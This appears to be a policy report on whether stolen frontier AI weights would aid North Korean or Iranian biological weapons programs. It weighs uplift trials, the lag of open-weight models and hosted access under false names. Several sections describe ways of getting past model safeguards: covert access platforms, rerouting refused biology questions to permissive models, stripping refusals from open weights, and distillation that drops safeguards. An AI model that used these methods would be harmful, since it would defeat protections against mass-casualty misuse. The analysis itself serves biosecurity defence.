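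Iraq worked on biological weapons from the mid-1980s until the 1991 Gulf War. It had money, imported equipment and some scientists with Western doctorates, but the bombs and warheads it filled were crude and would probably have worked badly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames authoritarian management as well as gaps in skill. South Africa's program never produced a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and members with science degrees, but all its biological attacks failed.

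Five cases are too few to separate the effects of skill, management, money and time. The Soviet Union built working weapons despite its secrecy, so a state can apparently make up for poor organisation by spending much more. Iraq's program lasted only about six years, and nobody knows what it would have achieved in 20. All five programs also ended before modern biotechnology made many laboratory tasks easier.

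The plant in Kazakhstan is the most useful case for judging what a stolen model could add, because its staff had detailed instructions and still needed experienced colleagues. The comparison is limited, though, because the staff could not ask written instructions why a step had failed, as they could ask a model.

### What a model and practice could replace

Staff can ask a current model that question. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on the same kind of test within a year. These tests cover practical problems that specialists normally learn to solve in the lab. But experts had to put each problem and its answer into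 words, so the tests leave out what they know but cannot describe.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult chemistry without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, because living material behaves less predictably and amateurs' failures are rarely documented.

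People disagree partly because they use one term for several kinds of knowledge. Manual skill comes from repetition, which a state can pay for without AI. A model can supply some practical judgement, such as working out why an experiment failed. A team also builds up knowledge of its own equipment and past mistakes, which no outside model has unless the team records it.

A lack of hands-on experience is less of a barrier for a state than for a terrorist group, because a state can let its scientists practise for years. But they can do that without a model, which weakens the case that a model would help them. If North Korea has worked on biological weapons since the 1960s and still cannot make reliable ones, practice alone has not been enough. A model would help most if the scientists lacked good feedback on failed attempts, which is hard to get when they work in isolation.

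### Trials in real laboratories

The largest public test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used a harmless virus and together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

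The trial's main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

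Other measures were more favourable to AI. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a statistically significant difference, though it was one of many comparisons. The group with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers used a statistical model to combine all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

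The models were least useful when participants needed exact technical details. People with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users.

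Specialists had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters predicted that 27 percent of the group with AI and 12 percent of the group without it would complete the central tasks. The forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

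Growing cells proved easier than the researchers had expected, even for people without AI. Teachers usually pass on that skill in person, so this is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument from tacit knowledge. All eight participants in a 2024 Anthropic laboratory trial also did surprisingly well, though Anthropic found no benefit from Claude. The trial was tiny and its procedures were basic, so it adds little to the larger result.

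### Tests on paper and on computers

AI has helped much more when participants only had to answer questions or write plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices were about four times as accurate with AI as with only the internet. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from outside science alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, each worked under one condition.

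Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests the novices used them poorly or rejected good answers.

In a trial that Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 much higher scores and found fewer critical failures in them. A similar experiment in 2023 found no significant difference, so the improvement in models between the two tests probably matters. But the participants did not have to carry out their plans, and a state that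 already employs biologists would start with a better plan than a novice's.

These results may differ from those of the Massachusetts laboratory trial because AI fills gaps in information before it makes laboratory work less difficult. The trial may also have been too short and too small to detect a real benefit.

### From novices to trained scientists

None of these trials tested a state weapons team. A participant who attended every session in Massachusetts had 156 hours in the laboratory, about a month's work for a full-time scientist. Ten scientists working for five years would have roughly 90,000 hours. The participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. A state program must do both, although a government can give those jobs to other people.

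Hong and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, think that trained users may benefit more from a model than novices do. A competent biologist could catch several of the problems in the trial, such as wrong sequences and unsuitable supplies. A state could also spend months training its staff to use the model, whereas the trial's participants had four hours of instruction.

They might also gain less, because they already know much of what a model would tell a beginner. Tripling one person's 2 percent chance of success may matter less than slightly raising a team's 30 percent chance. None of the trials measured a team's chance of finishing a whole project.

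There is less evidence on trained users, but it points to real benefits. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model saved even experts substantial time by giving them specific information, and that it was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Biologists with doctorates who took part in the trials found the model weak at judging which plans were feasible. Experienced specialists could make that judgement themselves, but a weak program may have few of them.

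In a separate test, OpenAI had a model suggest changes to a common, harmless laboratory procedure. The best combination of changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. The model chose the changes without human help, but scientists still had to set up and run the experiments, and the gains were specific to that setup. The result shows that a model can help a team improve a step it can already run and measure. A weapons program would need to measure its results reliably, or the model would be working from bad data.

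AI can speed up one step of a project without making the whole project much faster. For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic asked people in several industries how much AI was accelerating their work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), AI had not yet shortened biotechnology development much, largely because of physical bottlenecks. Biotechnology companies have skilled staff, reliable suppliers and legal access to the best models. If they have seen only modest gains so far, a sanctioned military institute is unlikely to see large ones.

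### What developers report

Developers have become more worried as their models have improved. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 the concern extended to helping better-equipped groups. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors make novel chemical or biological weapons.

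By June Anthropic's view had changed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. The two models have identical weights and differ in their filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside analysis of the company's document. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5, the public model, would therefore have the capabilities of Mythos 5.

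In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It also said that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate state weapons programs, which is close to the argument about stolen weights. Anthropic had a reason to stress the danger, because it was explaining why it had blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched the model. But the blocks also drove away customers, and the company probably would not have kept the blocks unless it believed the risk was real.

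The August Risk Report assesses known and novel weapons separately. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, but it is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company thinks its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A weak program could therefore benefit a great deal from a model that Anthropic judges to be below the threshold.

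The report estimates a low but very uncertain risk from novel weapons. Mowshowitz quotes it as giving a 1 to 10 percent chance that any one threat actor attempts to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. For ten such actors, the total risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz cites from the report.

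A stolen model would mainly affect the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it doubled that chance for one state, the state's contribution to the risk would rise to at most 1 in 250 per decade. That probability is small, but the event could kill many millions of people. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release.

Anthropic also assumes that its safeguards are in place when it rates overall risk as "low", so those ratings do not cover a stolen copy of a model. The company thinks sustained use of a model is more dangerous than a few exchanges, and a weapons institute could use its copy every day for years.

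In September Anthropic assessed its newer 5.1 models and again concluded that they could help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed for novel ones.

### Known weapons and novel ones

Known weapons are ones that some government has already developed. Anthropic worries about them mainly in the hands of individuals and small groups, because it assumes that better-resourced actors could already make them. Mowshowitz objects that making a task much easier matters even for a group that could eventually do it without help. He also objects that the assumption partly follows from the definition of "well-resourced".

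The assumption fits North Korea badly. The country's stolen money could exclude it from the concern about known weapons, as it could under Google DeepMind's threshold, even if its scientists still need help to make one.

Help with known weapons would add little to an advanced program that can already make them, but it could give a weak program its first usable weapon. A model is also better suited to helping with known weapons, because other people have already solved the main problems and the model may have learned from related public science. With a novel weapon, neither the model nor a weak team could easily tell a promising idea from a mistake, and the team would need far more testing.

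If the useful help consists of ordinary troubleshooting and better use of known science, a model could provide it without being as good as the world's best biologists. That makes the argument about weak states more plausible, but open-weight models may already provide much of this help for free.

### Failures a model would leave untouched

Secrecy damages a weapons program by separating people who need each other's knowledge. A model could relieve some of that isolation, because a scientist who is not allowed to consult another institute could still ask the model about that institute's field. The answers would be a poor substitute for knowing what the institute tried last month and why it failed. For the model to provide that information, the security service would have to let both teams put their results into the same system, which is the kind of sharing a secretive government tries to prevent.

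Fear of reporting failure is harder to fix. Scientists who expect punishment may exaggerate their results, and managers then base further work on experiments that failed. A model's advice would be based on the same false results unless someone gave it the real ones. Scientists might be more honest with a machine than with their superiors, but probably not if they thought the security service was reading their questions.

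North Korea's missile program suggests that this fear does not always prevent progress. The government has publicly admitted several failed satellite launches since 2012 and has kept working on its rockets. But laboratory staff can conceal or misreport a failed batch far more easily than engineers can hide a rocket explosion from the leadership, so success with missiles is only partial evidence that North Korea could manage a biological program equally well.

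Shortages would also remain. A team could use a model to learn why an experiment needs a particular machine, but it would still have to get the machine through customs and keep it running during power cuts. Shortages might even become more noticeable, since a team that solves its scientific problems faster will be waiting for supplies sooner. This may only delay a favoured institute, but at an ordinary one the supplies could matter more than any information from a model.

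## What open-weight models and hosted access already provide

North Korea can already download open-weight models for free and reach some American models through false accounts. A stolen model would help it only to the extent that it is better than the best model the state could get otherwise. This substitution argument is the main challenge to the fourth condition, that the state could not get the same help elsewhere. The gap in general ability is currently several months of progress, but nobody has published a good measurement of the gap in biology.

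### How far behind open-weight models are

Evaluators usually measure the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in ability was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking ability.

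The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found longer lags in general ability. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a figure only for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

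| Evaluator | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

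The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model would handle unfamiliar problems, which are mostly what a weapons program would face.

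Moonshot's Kimi K3 still seems to trail the newest closed models, although it first appeared to have caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a test of front-end programming, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind overall, and probably six. A fair estimate of the gap in general ability is four to eight months, though ten is possible.

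### Whether the lag holds for biology

The most direct comparison of open and closed models in biology is more than a year old. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best open and closed models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

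Closed models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 the American biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52 percent on a test of practical virology, higher than any of the human specialists who had taken it. Open-weight models may have improved just as fast. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is the best recent evidence that the general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones holds for biology, but it is one evaluator's test of one model.

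CAISI's results suggest that the size of the gap depends on the kind of task. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83 percent. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent. The first test asks for short answers, while the second requires many steps that depend on one another. A weapons scientist might therefore lose little by using a free model for an explanation or a second opinion, but much more by using one as an agent to manage a long series of analyses. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and neither government has published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology.

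### Safeguards on free models

CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but many more than the American models, and in greater detail. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. In SaferAI's trial, the model refused none of the biology tasks. A state running its own copy could remove any remaining refusals.

A developer could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers have tested this mainly on biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in these models after filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents could help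 people undo this kind of safeguard.

These results may not apply to language models, which learn from different material. But filtering has another weakness, because a state's scientists could give the model published papers that its developer had left out of the training data. Filtering would probably hinder a trained biologist less than an amateur, who would not know which papers to look for.

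### What a theft buys

Suppose a closed model becomes good enough to help a weapons program in month 0, and an open-weight model reaches the same level in month 9. A state that has a stolen copy running in month 3 gets that help six months sooner than if it had waited for the open model. From month 9, the stolen copy gives it no advantage at that level, because it could download an equally capable model. The lead shrinks by a month for each month that the theft is delayed or the open model arrives sooner.

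| Open model reaches the level | Gain if the stolen copy runs from month 3 | Gain if it runs from month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 1 month | None |
| Month 6 | 3 months | None |
| Month 9 | 6 months | 1 month |
| Never | No end date | No end date |

Slow copying also shortens a thief's lead over open-weight models. If limits on outgoing data stretched a theft that began in month 0 to 200 days, less than two and a half of the nine months would remain. But the published lags are measured from one release to another, and developers finish training a model before they release it. A thief already inside the company could take the model before its release and gain more time than those lags suggest.

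In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced groups. If open-weight models trail by four to eight months in biology as well, one should reach Mythos 5's level between October 2026 and February 2027. A state that got a stolen copy working in December 2026 would therefore have it at most two months before an open-weight equivalent, or four months if the lag were ten months.

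Month 0 is hard to identify because companies set their thresholds in different places. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, reports that OpenAI rates GPT-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical risk. Google DeepMind places Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for such weapons. Anthropic took precautions because Claude Opus 4.8 might help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but it judged the model below its threshold for helping experts make novel ones. Models could cross a threshold for known weapons many months before they cross one for novel weapons.

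A few months matter little to a program that takes years. Suppose a model lets a five-year program work one and a half times as fast. Stealing that model six months before a free equivalent came out would bring the finish forward by only two months, because six months of work without the model would take four months with it. Even if the program could do nothing without the model, the theft would save six months out of 60. To keep its advantage over free models, the state would have to steal a newer model every few months.

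Six months could matter more in a war, or to a team stuck on a single problem that only the stolen model could solve. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months, but developing and stockpiling a new vaccine usually takes much longer, so defenders against biological weapons would gain less from the lag even if nobody stole a model.

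The lag would matter most if open releases stopped, or if developers kept biological ability out of them. North Korea could keep every model it had already downloaded, but it would no longer gain biological ability from open releases. Each new closed model would then make a theft more valuable.

### Kimsuky's local models

At least one North Korean group appears to be using this free alternative. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, reported that Kimsuky, which spies on officials and researchers, had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run AI models on the user's own computers. Genians also found software for searching document collections with a model, tools for building AI agents, and the programming assistant Cursor. KSL's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* carries a Reuters account of the findings, which nobody has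 independently verified.

If Genians is right, North Korean spies want AI they can use without sending stolen documents to a foreign company, and know how to set it up. Biologists in a secret program would have the same reason to keep their work off outside computers. But the software is free and easy to install, and Genians' findings concern hacking and espionage, so they are not evidence that any weapons institute has asked for a model.

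The findings also do not show whether Kimsuky is satisfied with the models it has. A group that finds free models useful may see no reason to steal, or it may learn their limits and want something better. Some free models are harder to run than others. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. It would need several times as much hardware as the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3.

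### Hosted access under false names

OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but people who may work for its government have used ChatGPT anyway. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of Korean-language accounts that the company banned for seeking help with malware, deceptive emails and password theft. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that a security company had described. OpenAI could not independently attribute the accounts to North Korea, and it found no evidence that its models gave the users abilities beyond what was publicly available.

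The evidence on biology comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported either medicine or weapons. In all five, the scientists got around Anthropic's regional restrictions or otherwise hid what they were doing. Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. It withheld their countries and institutions, so the report doesn't show whether any were North Korean or Iranian.

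The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and used an arrangement that kept Anthropic from retaining the content. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

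Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous influenza virus. Filters on Anthropic's better models confined this work to two of its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Other users got more help. A customer of an illicit reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filter blocked little of the work on two toxin projects, because it targets known weapons that could cause a catastrophe and the researchers were designing new molecules with possible medical uses.

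State-backed scientists can get substantial help through hosted access if their work looks legitimate. A weapons program could disguise many of its questions as legitimate work, but it would face risks that it would avoid by running a model on its own computers.

| | Hosted access under a false name | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Up to the best public model, minus what the filters block | Several months behind | As good as the frontier when stolen |
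| Secrecy | Developer or reseller may see the questions | Nobody outside sees them | Nobody outside sees them |
| Refusals | Strict in parts of biology, and hard to avoid for long | Weak and removable | Removable, with no outside filters |
| Reliability | Access can end any day | Permanent | Permanent, but without updates or support |

Illicit resellers make the problems of secrecy and reliability worse. Anthropic found one that claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but stole customers' passwords and passed their questions to a different model. A weapons scientist who used such a service might never know which model had given the advice.

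Using a Chinese company's hosted service would not guarantee secrecy either. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers to train their own models. Some of the requests DeepSeek forwarded came from a person handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and they exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. A North Korean institute that thought it was using a Chinese model could likewise reveal its work to an American company.

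The strongest substitute for theft is therefore an open-weight model that the state downloads and runs itself. The state could also use hosted models for questions that look innocent. According to Anthropic, a defence researcher in China used both kinds of model for conventional weapons work, building software for suppressing air defences with Claude and connecting it to a model running on an internal network.

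Banning a user also cannot undo the help they already received. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built a set of simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. The group's one known test flight appears to have failed.

### Whether the substitutes will keep up

Open models could trail the frontier by only a few months and still be decisively less capable if the frontier advances fast enough. Mowshowitz argues that Kimi K3 is fewer months behind than earlier open models, but that "the months are denser now" because the frontier moves faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and AISI says its earlier results do not predict whether open models will match them. If AI systems speed up AI research, companies with the most chips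 could widen their lead.

This reply is stronger for novel weapons than for known ones, because a decisive lead over free models adds little when those models are already good enough for the ordinary troubleshooting that known weapons require.

Open models also catch up quickly partly because some are trained to copy closed ones. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 in a campaign to distil its abilities into Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Anthropic, a model trained on such answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology, and it does not inherit Claude's safeguards. When companies release distilled models openly, North Korea benefits without stealing anything itself. Better defences against distillation might make open models lag further behind, and so make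 the weights of closed models more worth stealing.

Developers may also stop offering their strongest models to the public. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that some companies already limit how quickly the public can use AI agents that operate biological software. Anthropic now thinks programs for trusted users are the only safe way to provide frontier biological abilities. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, similarly supports keeping the most dangerous abilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, while preserving access for accredited researchers.

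Open-weight developers have been less willing to hold back. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company then released them. The delay shows that a Chinese developer will postpone a release over safety, but the concern was hacking rather than biology, and two weeks makes little difference to someone deciding whether to steal weights.

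Restricting access to dangerous abilities makes sense, but the more successfully developers keep those abilities out of open-weight models and public services, the more a state could gain by stealing the weights of a model that has them. A company that withholds a model because of what it can do in biology therefore has more reason to protect its weights than one whose model is about to have an open-weight equivalent.

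## Why North Korea or Iran might or might not want biological weapons

An AI model, whether stolen or freely available, adds to the danger only if the government that holds it wants a biological weapon. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, so a biological weapon would have to do something for it that nuclear weapons cannot. Iran has no nuclear weapon, so it might want a biological weapon for purposes that North Korea's nuclear weapons already serve. Outsiders mostly have to infer what the leaders of either country want, and Harris notes that the US government admits to only fragmented insight into North Korea's biological intentions.

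### North Korea's nuclear arsenal

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that North Korea had assembled around 60 nuclear warheads by January 2026 and had enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites outside experts who put the assembled total at about 50. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reports a much higher estimate of 127 to 150 from Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in South Korea. Lee expects about 200 by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040.

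Much of the disagreement is probably about uranium. Lee attributes only 15 to 19 of the weapons to plutonium, which comes from a reactor that satellites can watch. The rest depend on uranium from enrichment plants whose output foreign inspectors cannot check. But even 50 warheads are enough to threaten Seoul and Tokyo, and US intelligence agencies say that North Korea has tested missiles able to reach the whole United States.

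A 2013 law describes North Korea's nuclear weapons as a means to deter attack and retaliate, and lets only Kim Jong Un order their use. A 2022 law also allows pre-emptive nuclear strikes in some circumstances, including threats to the leadership, according to the Miami Herald's *North Korea nuclear arsenal seen expanding rapidly, report says*. At this year's party congress, the government called its status as a nuclear power "irreversible and permanent".

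North Korea took up chemical and biological weapons after the Soviet Union refused to give it nuclear ones, according to *Characterizing the Risks of North Korean Chemical and Biological Weapons, Electromagnetic Pulse* (Bennett, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a joint study by RAND and the Asan Institute. North Korea now has its own nuclear weapons, and the study finds that it relies on these, rather than on chemical or biological weapons, for deterrence and coercion in peacetime. Parachini (2018) suggests in *North Korea's CBW Program* that the country may have only biological defences and no biological weapons, because its leaders count on nuclear weapons for survival and do not see biological ones as an effective deterrent.

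The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it had thousands of nuclear warheads, but the Soviet Union, which also had thousands, secretly expanded its biological program in the 1970s. A nuclear arsenal therefore removes one strong motive for biological weapons but doesn't rule out others.

### What a biological weapon could add

One possible motive is deniability. Radar can trace a missile to its launch site, but an outbreak might look natural at first, and investigators could take months to identify the source. This would suit North Korea, which denies its cryptocurrency thefts and the killing of Kim Jong Nam. However, a secret attack is useless for coercion, because the victim has to know whom to give in to. North Korea would also be an obvious suspect, and the United States might retaliate without conclusive proof. Bennett and colleagues think fear of retaliation that could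 bring down the regime has probably held North Korea back in peacetime.

Others think North Korea might use biological weapons openly, expecting a milder response than a nuclear attack would bring. The Week's *How significant is the North Korea germ warfare threat?* quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, who says North Korea is far more likely to use biological weapons than nuclear ones. Bennett and colleagues warn that a nuclear "shadow" may make North Korea bolder with its other weapons, because its enemies would hesitate to retaliate against a nuclear power. If so, having nuclear weapons makes biological weapons more useful to North Korea rather than redundant.

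The disagreement comes down to whether Kim believes the United States would hold back. Parachini notes that American policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. North Korea also has much safer ways to apply pressure than a biological attack, which would bring an uncertain gain. It sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island in 2010, and neither attack led to war.

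A war would change these calculations, since a regime that already expects to be destroyed has less to fear from retaliation. Bennett (2012), in *Deterring North Korea from Using WMD in Future Conflicts and Crises*, argues that North Korea would probably use chemical and biological weapons for military aims, such as disrupting ports and airfields and slowing the arrival of American troops. This is the most convincing motive for having biological weapons. But diseases take days to develop, and their effects are less predictable than commanders want. North Korea could also use its chemical weapons for many of the same purposes, and its smaller nuclear weapons for others.

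North Korea could also keep a hidden biological stock as a reserve in case an American first strike destroyed its nuclear forces. This made more sense when it had only a handful of warheads. It now has dozens, and mobile missiles to carry them. The 2022 law is also meant to address the fear of a first strike, by allowing North Korea to use nuclear weapons before its leadership is lost.

### Secrecy, contagion and allies

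North Korea displays its missiles but hides whatever biological weapons it has, and weapons cannot deter an enemy who does not know about them. But CSIS's *More Than A Nuclear Threat* argues that the possibility of North Korean biological weapons already gives the country leverage, because American planners have to prepare for them. If suspicion is enough, Kim doesn't need a working weapon, and a stolen AI model would not make the bluff more effective. Bluffing is also dangerous. Parachini recalls that Saddam Hussein avoided admitting that Iraq had abandoned its weapons because he feared looking weak, which confused foreign assessments before the 2003 invasion.

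The strongest evidence that North Korea fears disease is its response to COVID-19. It sealed its borders at the start of the pandemic and ordered guards to shoot people who tried to cross, according to Michigan Public (2022). Those killed included a South Korean fisheries official who had apparently tried to enter by sea. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that the closure worsened shortages of food and medicine.

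Covid-19 still reached North Korea. The government first admitted an outbreak in May 2022 and soon counted more than 1.2 million people with fever and 50 deaths, according to Human Rights Watch's *North Korea Acknowledges Health Crisis amid Covid-19 Outbreak* (2022). Victor Cha, an American specialist on Korea, told Think Global Health that the population was completely unvaccinated and had no public health system, and that the leaders were "very worried".

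North Korea's government was probably afraid of infection, since it closed its border for more than two years and shot people who approached the border. But the closure may also have appealed to the government as a way to stop smuggling and foreign news. And in September 2021 it turned down three million doses of a Chinese vaccine, which would be a strange choice if its leaders feared the virus above all else.

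That fear could plausibly affect North Korea's decisions about weapons, though no public evidence shows that it has. A contagious disease released in South Korea or Japan could reach North Korea, where few people would have immunity and hospitals could do little. This is a reason to avoid contagious agents, but not biological weapons that do not spread from person to person. Yet the United States judged this year that North Korea is still pursuing contagious pathogens. Either Kim is less worried about such weapons than the border closure suggests, or some of the work is defensive.

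North Korea also has more to lose diplomatically than it did a few years ago. China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang in June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*. The commander of US forces in Korea said in 2025 that Russia was giving North Korea more space, nuclear and missile technology in return for its help in Ukraine. China would be especially angry about a contagious weapon, because an accidental outbreak could spread across the two countries' long border.

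China and Russia have grown more tolerant of North Korea's nuclear program, which they once voted to punish. Washington has publicly accused North Korea of having a biological program for years, with no visible effect on its relations with either country. Another accusation would probably change little, but North Korea could lose China, its main trading partner, after a confirmed accident or attack. Kim therefore has more reason to keep a program small and quiet than to have none.

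### What the Syrian deals suggest about sales

North Korea might also want biological weapons to sell them or the technology behind them. Its dealings with Syria are the best evidence of what it would be willing to sell. In September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Syria had been building a secret nuclear reactor at the site Israel bombed in 2007. Inspectors also verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal in fuel rods at another site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

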